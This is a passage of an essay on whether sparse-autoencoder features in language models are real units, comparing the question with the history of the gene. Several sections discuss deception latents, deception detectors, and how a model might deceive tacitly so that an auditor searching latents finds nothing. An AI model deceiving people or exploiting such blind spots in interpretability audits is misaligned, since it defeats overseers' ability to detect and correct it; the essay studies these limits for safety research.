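# Are neural network features real units? A comparison with the debate over the gene

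## Background on neural network features and on genes

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical steps. Training sets the numbers that govern those steps, and nobody chooses them one by one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Interpretability research tries to find out what they learn, and its mechanistic branch does so by studying the computation inside the network. Explanations in that branch usually refer to *features*. A feature is supposed to be a unit inside the network that carries information about a property of the input, such as whether a text is in Korean, and that the network uses to compute its output. It is an open question whether networks really contain such units or whether they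 are artifacts of the methods used to search for them. Biologists and philosophers have argued over a similar question about the gene for more than a century.

### Activations and directions

Most of this research concerns language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long. These numbers are the model's *activations*. In the transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, which all later layers read.

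A list of *n* numbers is also a point in a space with *n* dimensions, so we can speak of directions in that space. With three numbers, (1, 0, 0) points along the first axis and (1, 1, 0) points midway between the first axis and the second. To find how far an activation extends along a direction, we scale the direction to length one, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent properties of the input as directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cite a well-known example from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen". Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and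 fails in others.

The easiest directions to examine are the axes. In layers that apply a nonlinear function to each entry separately, each axis corresponds to a *neuron*. Researchers at first hoped that each neuron would respond to one recognisable property, and some neurons do. The image network InceptionV1, for example, has neurons that detect curves. But it also has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites this example and describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like these are *polysemantic*, and an observer can infer little about the input from seeing one fire. In the residual stream, the axes have no special status. One could rotate every list there, undo the rotation in the weights that read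 from it, and get a model with different axes but identical behaviour.

### Superposition

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Each neuron would then contribute to many features. A network could fit the extra features because, although a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*.

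Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen. They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial input properties of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent from 80 percent of inputs, the network stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon.

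The pentagon shows why superposition is worthwhile only if properties rarely occur together. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so one property present at strength 1 causes a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on the remaining two. The network's ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and subtracting a small constant beforehand can remove the 0.31 as well, so a property that occurs alone produces no false readings. But if two properties that are not neighbours occur together, each gives a reading of only 0.19, while the absent property between them reads 0.62.

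The experiment shows that superposition can occur, but the paper reporting it says it is very unclear what would carry over to real networks. In a 2026 survey of the field, Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive properties, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one property, the average prediction penalty is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two unrelated properties, the penalty falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training will therefore favour the neuron that fires for two properties, even though no directions overlap.

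### The sparse autoencoder

If features lie along overlapping directions, the axes will not reveal them, and researchers need some other way to find the directions. Their main tool since 2023 has been the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few ingredients at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this version:

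$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathrm{enc}}x + b^{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W^{\mathrm{dec}}f(x) + b^{\mathrm{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{\cdot,i}\|_2$$

The first line is the encoder. Its input *x* is a list of *n* activations from the network under study. The table of weights $W^{\mathrm{enc}}$ has *m* rows, with *m* usually much larger than *n*, and $b^{\mathrm{enc}}$ holds one constant per row. The output *f(x)* is a list of *m* non-negative numbers. Each of these numbers is called a *latent*, and a latent is active when it is above zero.

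The second line is the decoder. Each latent has a corresponding column of $W^{\mathrm{dec}}$, which is a direction in the original activation space. Together, the columns are called the *dictionary*. The decoder multiplies each direction by the strength of its latent, then adds the results and a constant offset $b^{\mathrm{dec}}$ to produce $\hat{x}$, an approximation of *x*.

The third line is the loss, which training minimizes on average over a large body of activations. Its first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. Its second term penalizes every active latent in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The factor $\|W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{\cdot,i}\|_2$ is the length of the latent's direction. Without it, training could lower the penalty without changing anything else by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening all the directions to match. The penalty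 uses strengths instead of a plain count of active latents because a count changes in jumps and so provides no gradient for training.

Suppose *x* is (3, 4), the dictionary has three latents, the decoder's offset is zero and λ is 0.2.

| Latent | Direction | Encoder row | Constant | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 0 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) | 0 | −6 + 4 = −2 | 0 |
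| C | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.5 | 1.8 + 3.2 − 0.5 = 4.5 | 4.5 |

Only latent C is active. The decoder returns 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8), which is (2.7, 3.6). The squared error is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, the penalty is 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9, and the loss is 1.15.

A different encoder could have switched on A at strength 3 and B at strength 4. That would rebuild (3, 4) perfectly, but the penalty for activity would be 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, making the total loss higher than with the single latent. Training therefore favors the single latent, even though the pair gives the more accurate reconstruction. No term in the loss measures what the original network goes on to do with *x*. Bricken and colleagues point out an advantage in this, which is that researchers can use a latent's downstream effects as a separate check.

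Dictionaries used in practice are far larger. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model that the AI company Anthropic released in March 2024, and trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65 percent of the latents were never active over a sample of ten million tokens. Other latents were very specific. One responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, though the SAE was trained only on text.

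### Latents and features

A latent is an output of a method, whereas a feature is something researchers suppose the network contains. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, define the units of their SAE as features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two terms in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, where they describe a latent as a learned feature of the SAE rather than a feature of the data.

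The worked example shows what can go wrong without the distinction. If the network uses direction (1, 0) for "blue" and (0, 1) for "square", and its later layers read the two separately, then the activation (3, 4) contains two features. The SAE represents them with one latent, C, and a person who looked at the inputs that activate C would label it "blue square". The label would be accurate, since C does fire on blue squares, but C would not be one of the network's parts. Leask and colleagues use the same illustration and attribute the merging to the penalty on active latents. Another network might treat blue squares as a single unit and use exactly the direction C. Its activation would also be (3, 4), so nobody could tell the two networks apart from the activation alone.

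There is also no agreed definition of a feature against which to check a latent. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first, any function of the input, admits arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, any property that humans can understand, excludes chemical structures that no human has yet described but that a network predicting how proteins fold could rely on. They used the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that it was slightly circular. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. They also advise researchers to present what an SAE finds as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models consist of features or whether features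 are a convenient description after the fact. They took no side, though they thought the recurrence of similar features in different models was evidence that features have some existence of their own.

### The gene as a precedent

The gene, too, began as an inference. When Gregor Mendel crossed yellow peas with green ones in the mid-nineteenth century, the second generation had about three yellow peas for every green one. When he tracked colour and shape together, the four combinations appeared in the ratio 9:3:3:1. In *The Theory of the Gene* (1917), the American geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan inferred from these ratios that the hereditary material must contain separate elements that part cleanly when germ cells form, and that the elements for colour must sort independently of those for shape. Nobody had observed such an element. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen had named it the "gene"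 in 1909 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gene*, meant the word to be "completely free of any hypothesis" about what genes consist of or where they are. Experiments in the 1940s and 1950s identified DNA as the material of heredity, and molecular biologists came to use "gene" for a stretch of DNA that cells copy into RNA, though the definition has kept changing.

This history resembles that of features in three ways. First, geneticists inferred genes from visible traits, much as interpretability researchers infer features from the inputs that activate a direction and the effects of altering it. Second, genes were useful long before anyone agreed what they were. Morgan argued that being able to predict the results of new crosses would be enough to justify the hypothesis, and in his 1933 Nobel address he said it made no difference to the experiments whether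 the gene was a hypothetical unit or a material particle. Researchers likewise use features without having settled on a definition. Third, more precise methods later made the unit harder to define in both fields. In the 1950s Seymour Benzer mapped genes in a virus in enough detail to show that the units of function, recombination and mutation differed in size. Similarly, larger SAE dictionaries often replace one latent with several narrower ones.

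Morgan also agreed with his critics that one can explain anything by assuming enough factors, and he called this the greatest danger of the method. To guard against it, he demanded the same kind of experimental evidence for every new gene that had established the first ones. The same danger applies with some force to a dictionary of 34 million latents.

The comparison has limits. Early geneticists could not look inside the cell for the thing they had inferred and had to wait for the discovery of DNA, whereas interpretability researchers can already read and change every number in a network. They disagree about which description of those numbers is right. Also, Mendel's ratios could have failed to appear, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) returns a dictionary whatever activations it trains on, so the existence of a dictionary is not evidence for features.

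### Why safety arguments depend on the answer

Developers judge the safety of AI systems mostly by testing how they behave. Barez and colleagues point out that such tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. They think internal evidence is most needed when a model's outputs may not reveal its intentions, or when a guarantee has to hold beyond the tested inputs. Much of that evidence now comes from latents. Templeton and colleagues found latents that seem related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but cautioned against reading much into their mere existence, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

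Suppose an auditor finds a latent labelled "deception" active in a model. This is a warning if the latent corresponds to a unit that the model uses when it deceives. But the latent might merely fire on text about lying, in which case summarising a crime novel would also activate it. An inactive latent is reassuring only if the dictionary includes whatever the model would use to deceive, and a reconstruction that leaves up to a third of the variance unexplained could easily omit it. Even if an engineer suppresses the latent and the deceptive answers stop, the model could still have another way to produce them. Barez and colleagues make a similar argument about refusal. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but this does not imply that the model has no other representation of refusal.

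## What it could mean for a unit to be real

Two researchers can agree on every measurement of a network and still disagree about whether its features are real, because they may mean different things by "feature" or "real".

### Three uses of "feature"

Some researchers use "feature" to mean a basic variable in the algorithm that a network carries out. They compare their work to decompiling a program, where an engineer tries to recover the programmer's variables from the machine code alone. But nobody wrote source code for a trained network, so there may be no single clean algorithm to recover. The most convincing examples come from small networks that learned simple mathematical tasks. Even among these, researchers have revised their explanation of a network that does modular addition more than once.

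In practice, people often use "feature" more loosely, to mean a noticeable property of the input that the model represents in a way that lets researchers change its behaviour sensibly. A direction for Korean text would count as a feature if strengthening it made the model write in Korean, even if the model built that direction out of something more basic. Theorists often assume that features exist. Elhage and colleagues, for example, fed their toy networks a list of ready-made properties, so they did not need to ask whether features exist.

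Elhage and colleagues settled on a more ambitious definition, under which a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. If networks use superposition because they have too few neurons, a network with enough neurons should give each feature its own. The definition assumes that the world divides into properties that any good network would pick out. It also excludes variables that are not properties of the input, such as a count of how many times an internal step has run. And because nobody has an independent way to tell when a network is large enough, failing to find a feature's neuron would never count as evidence against the feature.

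It may be better not to insist on one definition of a real unit. Suppose a network names the object in each of twenty pictures, which show blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. We could describe one of its layers with twenty variables, one for each picture, with four, one for each kind of object, or with two, colour and shape. All three descriptions can reproduce what the network does on these pictures. They lie on a spectrum from memorised cases, through groups of cases that the network treats alike, to the basic variables of the computation.

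The descriptions make different predictions about new inputs. If someone shows the network a blue pyramid, the description with two variables predicts that the network will still register the colour, while the other two predict nothing. A sparse autoencoder may nevertheless move towards the memorised end as its dictionary grows, because with one latent per picture it could rebuild every activation perfectly using a single active latent. The intermediate descriptions can still be useful, because if the network treats all blue eggs alike, a tester can check four cases instead of every possible picture.

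### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" is also ambiguous in all of these uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use it both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for something in the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal item the *vehicle* of a representation and the thing it stands for the *content*. For example, the printed word "cat" is a vehicle whose content is cats.

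The distinction matters because evidence about what a model represents may not show how it represents it, and vice versa. An experimenter might show that a model keeps track of a user's age without learning whether it does so with one direction, many neurons or something more complicated. A direction might also play a clear part in the computation while its content remains uncertain. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa's *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* gives an example from the eye. Neurons in the retina respond to light, but they also respond to pressure, which is why people see flashes when they press on their eyelids. Scientists describe these neurons as representing light and not pressure, because their response to light is what contributes to vision.

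A list of the things that activate a unit does not settle what the unit represents. Yet people and models often label a latent by reading the inputs that activate it most and writing down what those inputs have in common. Williams and colleagues mention several other things that might determine what a vehicle represents, including its effects on behaviour and its relations to other vehicles. They also report an argument by the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that information inside a model counts as a belief only if the model uses it to produce behaviour that fits its content.

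### What a survey of usage can settle

Neuroscientists use the word "represents" much as neural network researchers use "feature", as when they say that a pattern of brain activity represents a face or a sound. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed researchers to test how they apply the word. They sent more than 14,000 emails and advertised online, and 736 people completed the survey. The analysis covered 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers.

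Participants read about invented experiments in which a neuron or brain area became active when someone saw a face. They then rated six descriptions of this activity on a seven-point scale. Three treated the activity as standing for something (it represented faces, was about them or identified them). Two were causal (it responded to faces or processed them). The last was that it carried information about faces.

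A very large majority of participants agreed that cognition involves representations. But when asked about a particular example of brain activity, neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed that it represented faces, though they readily agreed that it responded to faces or carried information about them. Their answers about whether it represented faces clustered around the middle of the scale rather than splitting into two opposed camps.

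Favela and Machery also varied the details of the experiments. Whether the activity came from a single neuron or a whole brain area made very little difference. Telling participants that a wider network used the activity did not make them more willing to call it a representation either. Psychologists were more willing when the area responded only to faces than when it also responded to houses, but the effect was not clear for neuroscientists. In the last scenario, an area that normally responds to faces responded once to a house, and both groups declined to call this a misrepresentation. Most philosophers think that something can represent only if it can also misrepresent. On this view, smoke carries information about fire but does not represent it, because it cannot misrepresent it.

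Favela and Machery concluded that the concept of representation is imprecise and that scientists should either reform it or drop it. In a later summary, *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"*, they added the option of living with the imprecision, as biologists have with the gene. They also conceded, in reply to a reader, that participants may simply have wanted more evidence before saying that a brain had made a mistake.

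Others deny that unclear usage shows a concept is defective. Richmond (2023), in a commentary on the survey, argues that it does so only if the concept is meant to sort brain activity into representations and everything else. Engineers use fluid dynamics to model traffic without believing that traffic is a fluid, and asking them whether it is one would not show how the concept is useful to them. *Experimental philosophy of science* (2026) extends this criticism to surveys of how biologists apply the word "gene". Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa think the ambiguity is unavoidable for now, because neuroscientists do not yet know what a successful explanation of memory or perception will look like.

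A survey like this can show whether members of a profession apply a word by the same rule, but not whether the word refers to anything. Eighteenth-century chemists could have agreed perfectly about how to use "phlogiston", their name for a substance that burning supposedly released, even though no such substance exists. Vague usage doesn't show that a word refers to nothing, either. *Neural Representations Observed* argues that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate neural representations in the laboratory, and that these are therefore as real as neurons.

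The survey does expose a gap in that argument. If scientists cannot say what makes brain activity a representation, they may be observing and manipulating the activity without having shown that it represents anything. The same gap exists when someone steers a model with a latent and infers that the latent is a feature that represents what its label describes. This is an argument by analogy, though, because Favela and Machery excluded computer scientists when recruiting and have no direct evidence about interpretability researchers.

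### The strong feature hypothesis

Even if researchers agreed on a definition of a feature, it would still be an open question how much of a network consists of features. The most ambitious answer is that everything a network uses is represented as a direction, and that each of these directions has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, called this the *strong feature hypothesis* and argued against it in a 2024 essay.

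Either claim could be true without the other. A network might work entirely with directions that mean nothing to people, or it might represent familiar concepts in a more complicated format. If both are true, a large enough dictionary would describe the network completely, and an auditor could in principle establish that the network is safe by checking every entry. Smith was unsure how many researchers would defend the hypothesis if someone spelled it out, but he thought that plans to ensure safety this way depended on it.

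Several of his objections concern the idea of a single meaning. Concepts do not seem to have a natural smallest size. It is unclear, for example, whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds. A large dictionary might also fill up with merged latents like the one for blue squares, and in the limit it could learn a latent for every item of data. The dictionary would then become more exact without explaining how the network works. Meaning can also depend on context. In small language models, Smith found latents that appeared to track whether a noun was singular or plural in a particular computation. The same latents seemed to have a narrower role when judged by the inputs that activated them most.

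His objection to the other claim draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can act on knowledge without storing it as a separate item. Dennett called such knowledge *tacit*. *A problem to solve before building a deception detector*, which Smith co-wrote, gives the example of a chess program that searches through possible future moves. The program in some sense knows that one move is better than another, but this knowledge lies in the whole search, and nobody could read it from any one variable. A language model might have goals or deceive people in the same tacit way. The example shows only that this is possible, and Smith said he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model.

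One reply to Smith was that researchers using present methods could not tell whether the hypothesis is false or true of directions that people cannot understand. He answered that they could refute the claim about directions by finding a structure that plainly does a job in the network but is not a single direction, and he pointed to evidence for features with more than one dimension. Another reply was that directions are to be expected when a layer has to choose between two options. The simplest boundary between the options is flat, and a flat boundary has exactly one direction perpendicular to it, so we should expect the network to represent the relevant property along that direction. This seems right for simple decisions, but it is no reason to expect the same format everywhere.

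In a later review of his essay, Smith judged that he had been too cautious. He now thinks one argument was probably always fatal to any version of the hypothesis in which each feature has a single meaning: if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must explain how the feature understands the concept. He considers it more defensible, though still doubtful, to claim only that directions are a network's main internal format, whether or not people can interpret them. He also thinks that the strong hypothesis has lost much of its influence and that sparse autoencoders are useful for exploration but not for finding a model's true variables. He conceded, however, that a simple match between a direction and the state of deceiving might turn out to exist.

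The argument about understanding proves less than Smith suggests. Pointing to a latent for Arabic does not explain how a network recognises Arabic, which could involve anything from spotting letters to parsing grammar. But there could still be a unit that carries the result of that process and that later layers use. Together, the objections most weaken the case for a complete list of features, but they do not rule out that a single feature with good evidence behind it is real.

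### Five accounts of what makes a grouping real

Philosophers have mostly studied what "real" means in such cases through *natural kinds*, groupings that reflect how the world is divided and not only how people choose to sort it. Khalidi's *Natural Kinds* (2024) contrasts categories like "water" and "dog" with the category of things that are both round and green, such as Granny Smith apples and some tennis balls. Round, green things need not share anything else, so learning something new about one gives us no reason to expect it of the others. Philosophers disagree about what makes categories like "water" and "dog" better.

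Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam inspired the view that members of a kind share a hidden essence. All water, for instance, consists of H₂O. Every member of the kind must have the essence, and nothing else may have it. Philosophers usually add that the essence is internal, microscopic and inseparable from the kind in any possible world. The view is attractive partly because it explains how people can be wrong about what belongs to a kind, as prospectors were when they mistook pyrite for gold. A feature would be real in this sense only if all its instances shared some inner property that explained the rest of their behaviour. Many philosophers of science think that few kinds in any field meet such a strict standard.

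Richard Boyd proposed that a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some mechanism. No single property has to be present in every case, so a dog with three legs is still a dog. A feature that is a kind in this sense could have exceptions and borderline cases. To show that a feature is such a kind, researchers would need to find several properties that occur together when it is active, and the mechanism in the network that causes this.

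Muhammad Ali Khalidi drops the requirement of a mechanism. In *Cognitive Kinds*, he describes kinds as "nodes in causal networks", meaning properties, or sets of properties, that have systematic causal connections with others. He objects to the strict version of Boyd's view because often nothing can properly be called a mechanism, and because independent causes sometimes produce the same properties repeatedly without any stable balance. Khalidi also allows a kind to depend on relations and functions, which suits features well because what a direction does depends on the layers that read it. He suggests that kinds correspond to highly connected points in a diagram of causes and effects, but he has not worked this out in detail. Almost everything in a neural network has some cause and some effect, so whether a feature counts as a kind would depend heavily on how many connections are required.

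Dennett sets a weaker standard in his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*. A pattern is real if a description that uses it is shorter than an item-by-item list of the data. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours. A shape of five cells called a glider travels diagonally across the grid. The rules mention only cells, but someone who tracks gliders can predict much of what will happen without computing every cell. Dennett allows that a useful description may contain errors, and that people who accept different amounts of error may find different patterns that are equally real. By this standard, a feature could be real without occupying any one place in the network.

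John Dupré holds that there are many correct ways to divide up the same things. A cook who groups plants by flavour and a botanist who groups them by descent can both track real similarities. This pluralism still excludes arbitrary groupings, since giving a category like "round and green" a purpose doesn't make it less arbitrary. It also differs from antirealism, the view that there are no natural kinds, only more or less useful categories. Khalidi notes that an antirealist must then explain in some other way why certain categories are so much more useful than others.

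Williams and colleagues defend pluralism about interpretability. In their view, differences between the latents in dictionaries of different sizes are a problem only if there must be one true decomposition of a network. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This seems right when the competing descriptions are compatible, like descriptions of a body in terms of organs and in terms of cells. But if two decompositions predict different results from the same intervention, at least one of them is wrong about the mechanism, even if they serve different purposes.

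### A latent labelled "deception"

Suppose a sparse autoencoder produces a latent, D, and someone labels it "deception". Williams and colleagues cite the standard philosophical definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to form a false belief, which excludes jokes, fiction and honest mistakes. We cannot tell from the label alone whether D only represents deception or is part of the process by which the model itself deceives people.

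It is hard to find out which, because researchers need cases of deception that they can identify without using D. Khalidi describes a similar problem with intelligence tests. If intelligence is defined as whatever the test measures, the test cannot be wrong, but we also learn nothing from it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

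Leaving that difficulty aside, we can imagine three different results. In the first, D is active both on text about deception and on the model's own deceptive answers, but removing it changes nothing the model does. In the second, removing D makes deceptive answers rarer, and a larger dictionary replaces D with separate latents for lying, fraud and withholding information, each of which also affects the answers. In the third, the model systematically deceives people, but no latent or small group of latents corresponds to this. The table gives the verdict each account seems to imply for each result.

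| Account | D predicts deception but does nothing | D affects answers and splits into three | The model deceives but no latent matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden essence | D is not real | Not real unless all cases share an inner nature | Deception is not a real kind unless all cases share an inner nature |
| Cluster with a mechanism | Doubtful | D is real if one mechanism connects the three | Deception is real if a mechanism spread across the network sustains it |
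| Node in a causal network | Doubtful, since D has causes but no known effects | D and the three narrower latents can all be real | Deception is real if some state of the whole system has systematic effects |
| Real pattern | D belongs to a real pattern | D and the three narrower latents can all be real | Deception is a real pattern in behaviour |
| Pluralism | D is real for sorting text | The choice depends on the purpose | Deception is real for predicting behaviour |

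The accounts disagree most sharply about D, the latent that has no influence on the answers. Dennett's standard is compression, which we can measure in bits. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 conversations are deceptive. Recording which ones takes about 469 bits without any other information. Suppose also that D is active in 100 conversations, 90 of them deceptive, and that the other 900 include 10 deceptive ones. If we already know where D is active, the record takes only about 126 bits. D therefore saves about 343 bits, minus the bits needed to state the rule. By Dennett's standard that is enough for a real pattern, even though D doesn't affect the answers. The saving could disappear, however, if the next 1,000 conversations were mostly about crime novels.

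An essentialist would object even to the latent that affects answers. Deceiving someone involves that person's beliefs, which lie outside the network, so deception is a poor candidate for a kind with an internal essence. The exact mathematical definition of a direction does not answer this objection, because saying that all the cases lie along D only repeats how we picked them out, as with the things that are round and green.

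For Boyd, the important question about the split is whether a mechanism connects lying, fraud and withholding information, such as a shared step in which the model predicts what the user will believe. If the three go together only because they appear together in the training text, one could still argue that training is the mechanism, much as common descent helps keep the members of a species alike. But training no longer holds the cluster together when the model processes unfamiliar text, so a unit that is real in this weaker sense could fail in situations that testers did not foresee.

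The right way to group circuits can depend on purpose. Williams and colleagues imagine one circuit that hides dangerous capabilities from regulators, another that withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third that withholds a diagnosis and sends someone with chest pain to emergency care. An engineer studying how the model conceals information might reasonably treat all three as one kind. But a developer deciding what to remove has to separate them, because only the circuit that evades regulators is clearly harmful.

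Dennett would count a model's deception as real if attributing beliefs and intentions to the model predicts its behaviour well, even when no latent matches the deception. *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* compares this to gliders in Conway's Game of Life, which are stable and predictable although they appear in none of the game's rules. Deception could therefore be real without being a feature, in which case an auditor who searched the dictionary of latents would find nothing to flag.

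## How experiments changed the gene from 1909 to the present

### Johannsen's definition

Johannsen meant "gene" to express only the idea that "something" in the egg or sperm helps to determine a property of the organism. He claimed so little because he had found that a plant's appearance was a poor guide to what it would pass on. Beans from a single self-fertilising line vary in size, but when he bred from the largest and the smallest, the difference did not persist in their offspring. He separated the *phenotype*, an organism's observable characteristics, from the *genotype*, the whole set of its genes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that researchers could identify genes only when organisms with different genotypes also differed in phenotype.

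Johannsen's definition assumed slightly more about genes than he intended. In a translation quoted in *Queer Genes*, an article about research on sexuality, he writes that the determiners of traits are present in "unique, separate, and thereby independent ways". If "independent" meant that organisms inherit each gene independently of the others, there was already evidence against it. *Sex-linked Inheritance in Drosophila* (Morgan and Bridges, 1916) dates the discovery of *linkage*, the tendency of some traits to pass to offspring together, to 1906. Geneticists gave up the idea that all genes are inherited independently, but they kept the word "gene" and the idea that genes are separate things.

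### Maps made by counting flies

Linkage made it possible to map genes. A fly's chromosomes come in pairs, one from each parent. When an egg forms, the two members of a pair can exchange matching pieces, which is called *crossing over*. Morgan suggested in 1911 that the farther apart two genes lie on a chromosome, the more often an exchange will separate them. Alfred Sturtevant, an undergraduate in his laboratory, realised that the frequency of separation could therefore be used to measure distance. He later recalled working out the first map in one night, and he published the results in *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in drosophila* (1913).

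ROTEL's *Calculating map distances with a dihybrid testcross*, a textbook chapter, gives the counts from one of Sturtevant's crosses. He mated white-eyed, miniature-winged females with males that had the normal red eyes and long wings. Their daughters carried one chromosome with both mutations and one with neither. He then mated these daughters with white-eyed, miniature-winged males and counted the offspring.

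| Wings and eyes | Flies | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| Long, red | 395 | Original |
| Miniature, white | 382 | Original |
| Long, white | 225 | New |
| Miniature, red | 247 | New |

Of the 1,249 flies, 472 had a new combination, or 38 percent, so this cross puts the genes 38 map units apart. If the genes had been on different chromosomes, each class would have had about 312 flies, and if nothing could separate them, there would have been no new combinations. When Sturtevant pooled this cross with others, he had 1,643 new combinations among 4,749 flies, and the estimated distance fell to 34.6 units.

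If genes lie in a line, the distances between them should add up, a prediction that experiments could have contradicted. Morgan and Bridges found that the genes for yellow body and white eyes were about 1 unit apart, and that white was about 5 units from bifid, a wing mutation. Yellow and bifid were about 6 units apart. Once geneticists had measured a new gene's distance from two genes already on the map, they could predict how often it would separate from any of the others.

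Over longer distances, the percentages no longer add up. Morgan and Bridges include data on 435 flies from a cross involving yellow body, vermilion eyes and bar-shaped eyes. An exchange had separated yellow from vermilion in 32 percent of the flies and vermilion from bar in 28 percent, but yellow and bar were separated in only 49 percent, not 60. In the eggs that produced 23 of the flies, both exchanges had occurred, and the second had restored the original combination of yellow and bar. If we count both exchanges in each of these 23 flies, the total is again about 60 percent of the number of flies. Morgan and Bridges therefore calculated long distances by adding short ones. Their map has 56 units between the genes for eosin eyes and bar eyes, although no direct cross could give more than about 50 percent. Map distance had become a quantity calculated with the help of a theory about how exchanges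 happen, rather than a simple count.

### Chromosomes under the microscope

Breeding experiments alone could not show what carried the genes. Morgan and Calvin Bridges pointed out that more than a hundred fly traits fell into four linkage groups, and that the fly has four pairs of chromosomes. This match suggested that chromosomes carried the genes, but rare exceptions to the usual inheritance provided a better test. A female fly has two X chromosomes, while a male has one X from his mother and a Y from his father. A vermilion-eyed female mated with a normal male should therefore have vermilion-eyed sons and red-eyed daughters. Rarely, a daughter had vermilion eyes. Bridges inferred that she had received both of her mother's X chromosomes and a Y from her father. Under the microscope, researchers found females with two X chromosomes and a Y in the classes and proportions he expected.

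That result tied genes to a particular chromosome but did not show where they lay along it. By the 1930s, geneticists could locate them using the giant chromosomes in the salivary glands of fly larvae, which have visible bands. When a piece of chromosome was missing or reversed, researchers could compare the affected bands with the affected genes. The genes lay in the order that Morgan and his students had inferred from crosses, but the spacing was different because crossing over is more frequent in some regions than in others. Morgan had therefore been wrong to assume that the frequency of separation is proportional to physical distance.

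The agreement is impressive because the two methods could have failed in different ways. A mistake in sorting flies by eye colour would not move a band on a chromosome. But the methods agreed only about positions, which left open what a gene was and how it affected the body. Liu (2026), in *100 years of the theory of the gene*, quotes Morgan as writing that his theory "states nothing" about how genes are connected with the characters they affect.

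Because most traits depend on many genes and most genes affect many traits, geneticists could say only that a difference in a gene led to one or more differences in the organism. They also found that moving a gene to another place on a chromosome could change its effect. Richard Goldschmidt concluded in the 1930s that the chromosome acts as a whole and that separate genes do not exist. Most of his colleagues agreed that position mattered but still thought separate genes existed.

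### Benzer's tests

Morgan pictured genes as beads on a string. Each bead was the smallest thing that could mutate, the smallest thing that crossing over could move, and the thing responsible for a function in the organism. The fly experiments did not show that these three roles could belong to different units, largely because the experiments were too small. If crossing over separates two mutations in the same gene once in 10,000 offspring, a geneticist who examines 1,000 flies has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no separation. Sturtevant treated two of his six factors as sharing one location because nobody had seen them separate.

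The virus that Benzer mapped in the 1950s infects bacteria and multiplies so quickly that he could detect far rarer events. He collected mutants that had lost the ability to grow in one strain of bacteria, strain K, but could still grow in another, strain B. All the mutations lay in one small region of the virus's DNA. His *complementation test* showed whether two of these mutations had damaged the same function:

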